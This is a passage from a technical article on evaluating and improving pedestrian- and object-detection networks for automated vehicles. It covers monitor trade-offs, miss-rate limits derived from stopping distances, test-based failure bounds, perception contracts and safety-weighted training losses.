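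|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All of them | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors stopped nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all outputs. Their safety gain was 0.097, not much more than the 0.082 expected from rejecting the same number at random. The monitor of internal values was more selective, with almost twice the safety gain of random rejection. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

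Plotting the error rate among accepted outputs against the share of outputs accepted would make such weak results easier to spot. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, recommends using this risk-coverage trade-off to link network performance to safety requirements. In the earlier example, A has an error rate of 1.2% with 86.5% of outputs accepted, and B has an error rate of 2.0% with 98% accepted.

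### New anomalies and needless stops

A monitor that catches every error under one kind of image damage may miss most errors under another. Dario and colleagues added noise, fog and blur to the runway images. With random sensor noise, the monitor of image properties stopped every error at all three levels of severity. With medium frosted-glass blur, it stopped only 16% of them. A developer who had tested the monitor only on noise would have trusted it far too much. Evaluators should therefore reserve some kinds of damage for the final test.

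Monitors that rely on the network's internal values can fail when the network does. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and one such monitor stopped only about 6% of the errors. A monitor that checked image properties did better under that noise because it did not depend on the network, but for the same reason it rejected many images that the network could handle. In medium fog, it rejected 79% of images, although the network was right on 74%.

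Counting frames can also hide how often a monitor would stop the vehicle. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with damage such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels. If the monitor raised an alarm, the car stopped for the rest of the run. They scored the same monitor in two ways:

| What the metrics count | SG | RH | AC |
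|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In a full simulation, one monitor prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%, although it had seemed to stop most errors with few false alarms when tested on single frames. A false alarm in 6.5% of frames is enough to cause this loss of driving time. If the alarms were independent, the first would come after about 15 frames on average, and each run lasted 220 frames. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends running the same scenarios with and without a monitor.

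Even this simulation ignored the risk that a needless stop would cause a rear-end collision, because only hitting the pedestrian lowered the safety return. Guerin and colleagues found that a monitor's rejections can be dangerous for a drone choosing an emergency landing site. When the monitor rejected a good site, the drone sometimes had only worse sites left, and the safety gain for that image could be negative.

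The comparison of A and B therefore depends on how dangerous a rejection is. A's monitor rejects 135 of 1,000 outputs, counting both correct and wrong ones, while B's rejects 20. If each rejection carries a fraction $h$ of the harm expected from an accepted dangerous error, the two networks are equally safe when

$$10 + 135h = 20 + 20h$$

This gives an $h$ of about 0.087, so B is the safer choice if a rejection is more than about 9% as harmful as a dangerous error. That relative harm could be close to zero when the tracker can bridge a single rejected frame, and much higher when several frames in a row are rejected and the vehicle has to brake in dense traffic.

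## From a vehicle hazard to a limit the network must meet

Comparing two networks together with their monitors can show which is safer, but both could still be too dangerous for a vehicle. Developers also need a limit that a network must meet before they consider using it. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, argue that such limits should follow from the risk of a crash. Their scheme sets a separate detection range for each driving situation, with bounds on uncertainty and timing.

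### From stopping distance to a tolerable miss rate

Suppose the hazard is that the ego vehicle, driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), hits a pedestrian in its lane. If it takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 23 \text{ m}$$

The planner must therefore receive the detection before the pedestrian comes within 23 m of the front bumper. If the sensor sits 2 m behind the bumper, the network needs a detection range of at least 25 m. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 39 m.

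The next step is to count the frames in which the network can detect her. If she steps out from behind a van 30 m ahead, the vehicle covers the 7 m between 30 and 23 m in half a second, so at ten frames per second the network has about five frames. The vehicle travels another 1.4 m with each further frame of delay. If braking starts one frame too late, the vehicle hits her at about 15 km/h, and if it starts five frames too late, at 33 km/h. At an initial speed of 60 km/h, the stopping distance is 31 m, so no network could prevent this collision, and the planner would have to slow down near parked vans.

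The last step requires a judgement about acceptable risk. Suppose the developer accepts one collision of this kind per 100 million km and expects one such encounter per 1,000 km. That is 100,000 encounters over 100 million km, so the network can miss the pedestrian in all five frames in at most one of them. The limit could be looser if a radar detected some of the pedestrians that the network misses.

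### Misses that come in runs

It is tempting to turn this limit into a miss rate for single frames. If $p$ is the share of frames in which the network misses the pedestrian, and $q$ is the probability that it misses her again in the frame after a miss, the probability of five misses in a row is

$$P = p\,q^4$$

If frames are independent, $q$ equals $p$. In practice one miss often leads to another, so $q$ can be much higher:

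| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Five misses in a row, at a miss rate of 5% | Highest miss rate that meets the limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the miss rate (independent frames) | 3 in 10 million | 10% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.016% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 0.0015% |

A network with a 5% miss rate easily meets the limit if its misses are independent, but exceeds it by a factor of more than 3,000 if 90% of misses are followed by another.

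The result also depends on the tracker. Under the four-frame rule that Schreier and colleagues used, the tracker passes the pedestrian to the planner in time only if the network detects her in four consecutive frames out of the five. At a miss rate of 5%, this fails in 14% of encounters if misses are independent, but in only 6% if 90% of misses are followed by another. Scattered misses cause more failures under this rule because each one restarts the count.

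Developers can avoid these assumptions by setting the limit for whole encounters and counting how often the pedestrian's detection reaches the planner too late. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system that reacts to pedestrians, partly follows this approach. Its requirements apply to objects that the vehicle would reach within 4 seconds, according to the radar. The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. In 99% of five-frame sequences, recorded at ten frames per second, it must detect each pedestrian within 80 m in at least four frames.

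The sequence rule is the stricter of the two if misses are independent. With a miss rate of 7%, about 96% of sequences would pass, and the miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3% for 99% to pass. But the rule doesn't limit misses in the remaining 1% of sequences. If the network missed a pedestrian in all five frames of each, the failure rate would be 1,000 times the tolerable rate in the example above. The safety case also requires an accuracy of 93% within 80 m. Its developers took this figure from a published example, then checked it in a feasibility analysis and system tests. A figure chosen this way may be achievable, but it has no direct link to an acceptable number of collisions.

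### What a test without misses can prove

Suppose a network detects the pedestrian in time in all of $n$ independent test encounters. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a perfect result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 encounters without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 failure-free encounters, or 300 million km of driving if there is one encounter every 1,000 km. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, so the test would then need about 474,000 encounters.

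A network that only just meets the limit will probably fail this test. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it will average three failures in 300,000 encounters and has a 5% chance of having none. Even a network with a tenth of that failure rate has only a 74% chance of having no failures.

Bayesian statistics can reduce the testing needed by combining test results with earlier evidence. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives itself under limited conditions. The framework uses Bayesian data analysis among other methods. The reduction in testing depends on how good the earlier evidence is. If a tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the Bayesian bound after $n$ encounters without a failure is again about $3/n$.

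These calculations depend on what counts as an independent encounter. Successive frames are not independent. If the miss rate is 5% and 90% of misses are followed by another in the next frame, 1,000 frames from a continuous recording give about as much information about the miss rate as 56 independent frames. Separate encounters can also be related. Suppose testers record 300 encounters by driving past each of ten crossings 30 times. Light, background and road layout will be similar on each visit. If the correlation between failures at the same crossing is only 0.1, the 300 encounters are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 4%.

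In a simulator, thousands of encounters may share a few dozen pedestrian models, so a network that fails on an unusual coat may never be tested on one. If developers find three failures, train the network on those scenes and repeat the test, a perfect result no longer supports the bound, because they have fitted the network to the test and need new encounters. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test.

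### The distance within which nobody is missed

Instead of fixing a distance and measuring the miss rate, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2021), in *From Evaluation to Verification*, looked for the distance up to which a segmentation network finds every pedestrian. They start with the lowest IoU of any pedestrian up to a distance $d$, then find the largest distance at which this value still reaches a threshold $\delta$:

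$$\text{IoU}_{dist}(d) = \min\{\text{IoU}(p) : dist(p) \le d\} \qquad \text{dIoU}_\delta = \max\{d : \text{IoU}_{dist}(d) \ge \delta\}$$

The test used 486 images from the CARLA simulator with 1,196 pedestrians between 2 and 120 m away. The network missed no pedestrians within 54 m at a threshold of 0.15, and none within 33 m at a threshold of 0.5. Its mean IoU over all classes was only 53.9%, so a network with an unimpressive average can still perform well at close range.

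A result in metres is easy to compare with a stopping distance. With the reaction time and braking used above, a vehicle travelling at 62 km/h can stop within 33 m, and one travelling at 82 km/h can stop within 54 m. At 50 km/h, a range of 33 m leaves 10 m, or about seven frames, before braking has to start.

Still, the 33 m distance comes from one test set, and adding more pedestrians could only shorten it. If the pedestrians were spread evenly over the range, about 310 of them stood within 33 m. Detecting all of them would show only that the miss rate is below about 1%, even if their detections were independent. This bound is too generous, because the method sets the distance after the test, just short of the first failure. All images came from one map, which also supplied the training images, and all showed daytime scenes in the same weather.

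A worst-case metric is also sensitive to mistakes in the test itself. Lyssenko and colleagues traced an outlier near 52 m to an error in their own evaluation rather than a pedestrian the network had missed. The evaluation had put two pedestrians at very different distances into one box.

The metric doesn't limit false alarms either, because Lyssenko and colleagues calculate IoU only inside the box around each pedestrian. A network that labelled the whole image "pedestrian" would pass the 0.15 threshold whenever the person filled at least 15% of the box, so developers need a separate limit on false alarms.

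### Human perception as a pass mark

People drive with imperfect eyesight, so human performance could show how accurate perception needs to be. *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving* (Mori, 2024) builds on this idea and extends SHARD, a set of requirements Mori had published with Steven Peters. For each property of an object, he collected studies of how accurately people judge it. He set the limit near the best performance reported, so that a detector within the limit should be at least as good as an average person. For example, distance errors in the studies ranged from about 15% to 40%, and he chose 15%.

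He also forbids errors in the direction that he considers dangerous. A detector may place an object too near but never too far away. The last column below converts his main limits for a vehicle at 50 km/h and a pedestrian 23 m ahead who is crossing at 1.5 m/s:

| Property | Error allowed | At 23 m |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest point | 15%, too near only | 3.5 m |
| Direction, measured from the vehicle's heading | 5°, towards the heading only | 2.0 m sideways |
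| Closing rate (1 divided by the time to collision) | 10% plus about 0.2 per second, too fast only | 6 m/s |
| Angular velocity | 5% plus 0.03° per second, too slow only | 0.09 m/s |
| Delay before the first detection | 150 ms | 2.1 m of travel |

Once a detector has found an object, it must not miss that object in any later frame. Mori found no reason to require a constant identity for each object, because people can drive even though they often fail to notice when one object replaces another.

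The limits allow a detector to overstate the closing speed by 6 m/s, enough to cause needless hard braking, but require it to get the pedestrian's sideways speed right to within 9 cm/s. They are so uneven because each comes from a different kind of experiment. The studies of angular velocity often used points or patterns on a screen, while many of the distance studies had attentive people judge stationary objects in open spaces.

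Mori tested three detectors on nuScenes. About half of their estimates of each property erred in the forbidden direction, so almost every object had at least one failure. He therefore also counted failures without the rule on direction, using the best confidence threshold for each detector:

| Detector | Sensor | mAP | Failures relevant to collisions, per real object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 56% | 0.72 |
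| PointPillars | Lidar | 34% | 0.76 |
| FCOS3D | Camera | 32% | 0.82 |

Most of these failures were missed objects and phantoms. Without the rule on direction, the limit on closing rate is too loose to be safe. If the vehicle drives at 13.9 m/s towards a stationary car 50 m ahead, a detector could report a closing speed of 2.5 m/s and still pass. The test could not check the 150 ms limit because nuScenes has labels only every 500 ms, so a detector had to find each object in every labelled frame instead.

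To check the limits, Mori altered the objects given to a neural network that predicts how human-driven vehicles will move, and measured how much its predictions changed. The results supported the 15% limit on distance but suggested that 5° is too lenient for direction. That seems plausible, since 5° at 50 m is 4.4 m, more than the width of a lane. Errors in the forbidden direction changed the predictions less than errors in the permitted one. Mori points out that a small change in the predicted path can still be unsafe, so this result does not show whether the rule on direction is right. He did not validate the limits on speed.

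Matching people on every property may also be the wrong target. To work out which objects a vehicle needs to detect, Mori assumes that a surprised driver takes 1.5 s to react. At 50 km/h, a vehicle that reacts in 0.5 s travels 14 m less before braking, so it could detect a pedestrian later than a person would and still stop sooner. Human limits are more useful as a check on limits derived from stopping distance than as a replacement for them.

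A common shortcut is to multiply the failure rates of two sensors, which is valid only if their misses are independent. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, independence implies that both miss the same one once in a million encounters. Mori also constructed an ideal combination of detectors that fails only when every detector in it fails. For failure rates below 10%, this combination failed more often than independence would predict. Pairing a camera with a lidar was not substantially better than pairing two lidar detectors. Small or partly hidden objects are probably hard for all of the detectors.

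### Limits under which a controller is provably safe

A developer who knows the vehicle's controller can calculate how much error it tolerates. Suppose the controller starts braking when the reported distance to the pedestrian falls to 30 m. Braking must start before the true distance falls below 23 m, and the vehicle travels 1.4 m between frames, so the network may overstate the distance by up to 5.6 m. If engineers lower the trigger to 26 m for a more comfortable ride, the limit falls to 1.6 m.

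A perception contract is a general form of such a limit. For each true state $x$ of the vehicle and its surroundings, the contract $M(x)$ is the set of outputs that the network may give. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe the two conditions it must meet. With $h$ for the network, $e$ for conditions such as fog, $g$ for the controller, $f$ for the vehicle's motion and $R$ for a set of safe states, they amount to

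$$h(x,e) \in M(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x, g(y)) \in R \ \text{ for every } y \in M(x)$$

Conformance, on the left, means that the network's output stays within the contract. Correctness, on the right, means that the controller keeps the vehicle safe with any output the contract allows. If both hold in every state in $R$ and in all the conditions considered, a vehicle that starts in $R$ never leaves it.

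A moving vehicle has no access to the true state, so it cannot check the contract directly. Miao and colleagues work backwards from the network's output to the set of true states that could have produced it. They estimate this set with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights vary randomly between runs, so repeated runs give a range of answers. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in the set. If the reported distance is 30 m but the true distance could be from 24 to 31 m, it acts as if the distance were 24 m.

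They tested this in CARLA with a system that follows a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With real networks, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, and in the other 45 the vehicle hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average.

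The correction's success depended heavily on the controller. Of the 15 unsafe scenarios for each controller, it rescued 6 with one, 12 with another and all 15 with the third. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to states that fell outside the estimated set. On data that the Bayesian network had not seen in training, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, and the proof does not cover the other 8.8%.

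The proof also requires a measure of risk for which any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The paper's example, distance from the centre of the lane, doesn't have this property. Steering left is safe for a car at the right edge of its lane, but it could take a car on the left side out of the lane, even if that car is slightly closer to the centre. A measure that distinguished left from right would still have to rank positions on one side against positions on the other.

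A contract gives developers a clearly justified limit, but they still have to test whether the network meets it. A network that stays within its contract in 300 independent drives could still break it in up to 1% of drives.

### Who chooses the number

Safety standards mostly describe how developers should justify a pass mark and leave them to choose the number. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that can arise without any malfunction, such as a network failing to recognise a person in an unusual pose. It requires the absence of unreasonable risk, including risk from incomplete specifications and insufficient performance, but the developer must show which miss rate would be unreasonable. Mori (2024) found that neither road regulations nor safety norms gave specific thresholds for object detection.

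ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. In its development cycle, developers define safety requirements, collect data, select an algorithm and evaluate its performance, repeating these steps as they learn more. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has applied this cycle to a system that detects people near industrial machines. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, but does not prescribe a miss rate. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define their own performance metrics in its 2024 guidance on machine learning.

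The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* defines the performance of a competent and careful driver and uses it to decide which collisions an automated vehicle should be able to prevent. That performance is defined for the whole vehicle, so a developer still has to divide it among perception, planning and braking.

Engineers find this division hard. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), and the practitioners reported difficulty specifying requirements in advance, breaking them down and quantifying quality. Recording the assumptions behind each limit helps because they can change. For example, if a new planner raises the reaction time from 0.5 to 0.8 s, the stopping distance from 50 km/h grows from 23 to 27 m. The network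 then has two frames instead of five to detect the pedestrian behind the van, so a previously acceptable miss rate may now be too high.

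## Training a network with safety terms

If a network misses too many pedestrians within braking distance, its developers can train it to avoid the most dangerous errors. Ordinary training penalizes a dangerous error no more than a harmless one of the same size. Developers can add a safety term to the loss function, weight critical objects more heavily in it, or collect more training data from situations where errors are dangerous. They can train a network this way from the start, but fine-tuning an existing one takes less computation.

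### Why a loss needs a slope

At each training step, the program calculates how a slight change to each of the network's weights would change the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Where the loss is flat, slight changes to the weights don't affect it, so the calculation gives no direction for adjusting them.

Many safety metrics are flat almost everywhere. Suppose a developer wants to minimise the number of pedestrians missed at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Raising the confidence for a missed pedestrian from 0.30 to 0.31 is an improvement, but the number missed stays the same, so the metric's slope is zero. A pass-or-fail rule for bounding boxes has the same problem. Training needs a graded substitute that rewards each small improvement.

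A graded metric can also go flat once the network has satisfied it. Intersection over ground truth (IoGT), the share of the true box that the prediction covers, stays at 1 once the prediction covers the whole object. When Liao and colleagues built a loss from it in 2022, they therefore mixed it with an ordinary accuracy loss:

$$L = \lambda\,(1 - \text{IoGT}) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{acc}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and calculated IoGT from the volumes of the 3D boxes. Suppose a car extends from 8 to 12 m ahead and the predicted box has the right width and height. If the box extends from 6 to 14 m, IoGT is 1, and only the accuracy loss trains the network to shrink it. If the box extends from 13 to 17 m, IoGT is 0 and stays 0 when the box moves slightly, so only the accuracy loss trains the network to move it closer to the car.

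Unlike Liao and colleagues' metric, this loss also doesn't favour boxes that err towards the vehicle, although it does encourage larger ones. A box from 7 to 11 m and one from 9 to 13 m both cover three-quarters of the car, so both have a safety loss of 0.25.

Liao and colleagues trained the camera detector FCOS3D with this loss for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on a small version of nuScenes. They also fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on simulated parking scenes. In both cases, the detector's final mAP was close to that of a detector trained for accuracy alone, and its result on their safety score was higher. This increase was to be expected because the safety score includes IoGT. On nuScenes, accuracy rose more slowly and fluctuated more during training.

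Ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU), which gives more weight to an object's near side, does not go flat in this way, because only a perfect fit scores 1. Using 1 − EC-IoU as the loss trains a network to predict nearer positions when an object's distance is uncertain. Suppose that, given a camera image, a 4 m car is equally likely to be centred 9 or 11 m ahead. Under ordinary IoU, either prediction averages 0.67. Under EC-IoU with an exponent of 2, and ignoring sideways distance, predicting 9 m averages 0.70 and predicting 11 m averages 0.63.

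### Heavier weights for pedestrians in danger

Few pedestrians in a recording are in danger, so those few have little influence on an ordinary loss. If 20 pedestrians out of 1,000 are in danger and all 1,000 have similar losses, the 20 contribute 2% of the total. Giving each of the 20 a weight of 10 raises their share to 17%. But the training steps then become about as noisy as if there were only 467 pedestrians with equal weights, and the network may memorise the 20 with extra weight.

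Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, build the weight into the focal loss, a common loss for detectors that reduces the influence of objects the network already recognises. If the network gives a real pedestrian a probability $p$, the ordinary focal loss has the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$, usually with $\gamma = 2$. They subtract the pedestrian's criticality $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, from the exponent:

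$$FL_\kappa = -a\,(1-p)^{\gamma-\kappa}\,\ln p \qquad \kappa = \frac{2\kappa_c + \kappa_d}{3}$$

Here $a$ is a constant, and $\kappa_d$ falls with distance along the same kind of parabola that Ceccarelli and Montecchi use. The collision part $\kappa_c$ depends on the earliest time the vehicle and the pedestrian could collide under any movement the paper's motion models allow.

The formula mainly helps with pedestrians whom the network has half recognised. For a pedestrian with a criticality of 1, the slope of the loss is 42% steeper than usual at a probability of 0.5 and 2.3 times as steep at 0.7. At 0.1 it is 8% less steep, so the new loss does nothing extra for a pedestrian in danger whom the network has missed almost completely. Multiplying the loss by $1 + \kappa$ would instead double the slope at every probability.

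Lyssenko and colleagues tested the loss on two camera detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, which they had first trained on a related set of images. They then trained them for about four epochs on nuScenes images from the front camera. A pedestrian counted as critical if a collision was possible within 1.7 s and the distance was below 20 m:

| Detector and loss | Recall, critical | Recall, non-critical | Precision | AP |
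|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ordinary focal loss | 0.881 | 0.441 | 0.782 | 0.441 |
| RetinaNet, safety-adapted | 0.906 | 0.433 | 0.778 | 0.440 |
| FCOS, ordinary focal loss | 0.918 | 0.649 | 0.316 | 0.476 |
| FCOS, safety-adapted | 0.950 | 0.644 | 0.322 | 0.474 |

Recall rose for critical pedestrians with almost no loss elsewhere. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1 for every pedestrian worked less well, giving a critical recall of 0.899 for RetinaNet and only 0.830 for FCOS.

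But the validation set contained only 159 critical pedestrians, so the gains amount to four more detected pedestrians for RetinaNet and five for FCOS. Even if FCOS trained with the new loss detected every pedestrian that it detected with the old loss, plus five more, chance alone would make all five differences favor the same version one time in 16.

A simpler weight based on distance alone reached the same critical recall for both detectors. Lyssenko and colleagues conclude that distance can be a reasonable stand-in for criticality during training. But precision fell from 0.778 to 0.721 for RetinaNet and from 0.322 to 0.291 for FCOS, so the simpler weight led to more phantoms. Neither version gives dangerous phantoms a heavier weight, because a phantom has no labelled position from which to calculate its criticality. Lyssenko and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

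Developers also use heavier loss weights to train driving world models, which are networks that generate video of how a traffic scene might continue. Other road users often fill only a small part of the image, so the background dominates an ordinary loss. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) raises the weight of the regions around road users in a second stage of training, and adds videos of accidents to the data. All these regions get the same weight, so a parked car gets as much emphasis as a child in the road.

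### Treating perception errors as decisions

None of these losses accounts for what the vehicle would do with a wrong output. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculate the consequences of each error for a given controller and then train the network to avoid those with serious consequences.

In a true state $s$, the network gives an estimate $\hat{s}$, so its error is $\varepsilon = \hat{s} - s$. The controller $g$ acts on the estimate, and the system moves to a new state $s'$. Corso and colleagues describe this with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and on the action taken there. The action would normally be what the vehicle does. They make the perception error the action instead and treat the controller as part of the surroundings:

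$$T_\pi(s' \mid s, \varepsilon) = T\bigl(s' \mid s,\, g(s+\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

$T$ is the probability of reaching $s'$. A policy in such a model is a rule for choosing actions, and here the policy $\pi_e(\varepsilon \mid s)$ gives the probability of each error in each state. Engineers can estimate this policy from an earlier network or from their knowledge of the sensor. Although the network doesn't choose its errors, treating them as actions lets engineers calculate the future cost of an error with the standard methods for actions.

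Let $Z(s,\varepsilon)$ be the total future cost if the network makes the error $\varepsilon$ in state $s$ and its later errors follow the policy. This cost is random, because the later errors are. The risk function is its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share $1-\alpha$ of possible futures:

$$\rho_\alpha(s,\varepsilon) = \text{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl[Z(s,\varepsilon)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Z \mid Z \ge \text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\bigr]$$

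$\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)$ is the cost that $Z$ does not exceed with probability $\alpha$. If the cost were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the risk would be 5 at an $\alpha$ of 0, 9 at an $\alpha$ of 0.8, and close to 10 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. A high $\alpha$ allows for the chance that the finished network will make worse errors than the assumed policy.

To calculate the risk, Corso and colleagues divide the states and errors into a grid and work backwards from the end of an episode, storing the probability of each of 50 cost levels for every combination of state and error. This takes less than a minute for the small problems in the paper, but the grid grows quickly as variables are added. With 41 values per variable, two variables give 1,681 states, while the four needed for one pedestrian's two coordinates and two speeds would give 2.8 million. A whole street scene would require an approximation,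 which they leave to future work.

The loss adds the risk of the network's current error to the ordinary loss $L$:

$$L_R(s,\hat{s}) = L(s,\hat{s}) + \lambda\,\rho_\alpha(s,\,\hat{s}-s)$$

The ordinary term pushes every error towards zero, and the risk term pushes the remaining errors in the less dangerous direction. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In a state where a crash is certain whatever the network reports, the risk is high but the same for every error, so the risk term has no slope and doesn't affect training.

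The same risk function determines where to collect more data. The weight of a state is the difference between the risk of the worst error and the risk of no error:

$$w_\alpha(s) = \max_{\varepsilon}\,\rho_\alpha(s,\varepsilon) - \rho_\alpha(s,0)$$

Corso and colleagues draw random states and keep each with a probability proportional to its weight. States in which failure is unavoidable get a low weight, as do states in which nothing can go wrong. The training set therefore consists mostly of states in which a correct output can prevent a failure.

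### A pendulum and a camera

The first test is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The network estimates the pendulum's angle and speed from two successive camera images, and a simple controller sets the torque. A tilt of more than 45° counts as a failure, which never happens when the controller has perfect perception.

An ordinary squared error penalises errors of the same size equally, but their effects on the pendulum can be very different. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians and the network estimates 0.4, the controller still pushes it back towards the vertical. If the network estimates 0, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling.

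Corso and colleagues' risk calculation produces a table, and their training software could not calculate slopes through it. They therefore trained a small neural network to reproduce the table and put that network into the loss in place of the table.

Trained with the ordinary loss on 10,000 noisy images, the network kept the pendulum up for an average of 234 steps out of a maximum of 500. Adding the risk term raised the average to 492. In a separate test with 50 training examples, a network trained on evenly spread states lasted 152 steps, while one trained on risk-weighted states lasted all 500 in each of five trials.

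These are the best results from five values of $\alpha$. The other values gave between 391 and 489 steps with the risk term and between 273 and 438 with the risk-weighted data. The averages over all five values are 466 and 390 steps, still far better than ordinary training. Performance fell when $\alpha$ was too high. Corso and colleagues think the risk function then becomes too pessimistic, because if it is always based on the worst future errors, almost every state has a high risk whatever the network predicts, and training does little to reward accuracy anywhere.

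### Avoiding other aircraft

The second test is closer to a real application. A camera on an aircraft looks for other aircraft, and a controller commands a climb or descent at 8 m/s if there is a risk of collision. The network only has to detect the other aircraft, and other equipment then supplies that aircraft's altitude and speed. Corso and colleagues trained a small version of the YOLOv5 detector on 10,000 images from a flight simulator.

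The only error they count as risky is a missed intruder. Because a confidence threshold has no usable slope, they use the confidence $\hat{p}$ to blend the risks of detecting and missing the intruder:

$$\rho_\alpha(s,\hat{p}) = \hat{p}\,\rho_\alpha(s,0) + (1-\hat{p})\,\rho_\alpha(s,1)$$

An error of 0 means the network detects the intruder, and an error of 1 means it misses the intruder. Suppose the risk is 20 with a detection and 120 without one. Raising the confidence from 0.30 to 0.31 then lowers the blended risk by 1, even though the detector still reports nothing. If the aircraft are so close that the risk is 120 either way, raising the confidence does not change the blended risk. Higher confidence lowers the risk most when there is just enough time left to avoid a collision.

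For the final test, they simulated 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft reacted. This means that the aircraft come within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically of each other at the same moment. They trained three networks with each method and measured precision and recall on separate, evenly spread images:

| Training | Near collisions | Precision | Recall |
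|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | baseline | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk term in the loss | slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Risk-weighted data | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

The best method removed more than a third of the near collisions while average recall rose by only 0.01, so a developer who compared these networks by recall would see almost no difference. Precision stayed steady, so the safer networks are not simply reporting an aircraft more often.

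Most of the gain came from the data, but the risk weights may not account for all of it. When Corso and colleagues turned a chosen state into an image, they sampled speeds of 45 to 55 m/s and nearly head-on headings, the same ranges they used for the test encounters. The ordinary training images showed intruders at any position and heading in the camera's view. Some of the gain could therefore come from training on images that resemble the test. A third training set with those speeds and headings but without the risk weights would separate the two effects.

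The method also trains the network for one specific controller. If engineers change when the aircraft starts to climb, different errors become dangerous, so the engineers would have to recalculate the risk and retrain the network. Corso and colleagues assume that each estimate depends only on the current observation, which excludes the trackers that most vehicles use.

### Six more epochs with EC-IoU

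Fine-tuning with EC-IoU needs no model of the controller, so it is easier to apply to an ordinary driving detector. In 2026, Liao and colleagues tried it on two camera detectors, PGD and PETR. They trained each for 12 epochs on nuScenes and then for six more, either with the original loss for box positions or with EC-IoU. The extra training took 16 to 18 hours on four graphics cards. The figures are averages of three runs, and NDS-USC is the group's combined score for accuracy and for boxes that cover the whole object without lying too far away:

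| Detector and loss | EC-IoU of matched boxes | NDS-USC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, original loss | 0.397 | 64.19 |
| PGD, EC-IoU with exponent 2 | 0.408 | 65.28 |
| PGD, EC-IoU with exponent 4 | 0.405 | 65.36 |
| PETR, original loss | 0.360 | 64.10 |
| PETR, EC-IoU with exponent 2 | 0.363 | 64.68 |
| PETR, EC-IoU with exponent 4 | 0.365 | 64.79 |

Ordinary accuracy also improved. With an exponent of 4, PETR's NDS rose from 52.07 to 52.52, which accounts for about a third of its gain in NDS-USC. The improvements are small, and without the spread between the three runs, it is hard to tell how much of them is due to chance.

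A 2024 experiment by Liao and colleagues suggests that much of the gain might not depend on the ego-centric weights. They fine-tuned PGD on KITTI with a loss based on either ordinary IoU or EC-IoU, then measured average precision for cars, using EC-IoU as the matching rule. Average precision rose from 14.48 before fine-tuning to 17.95 with IoU and 18.45 with EC-IoU. Ordinary IoU, which gives no special weight to the near side, therefore produced 87% of the improvement that EC-IoU did. The 2026 experiment has no version trained with ordinary IoU, so its gains include whatever ordinary IoU would have achieved.

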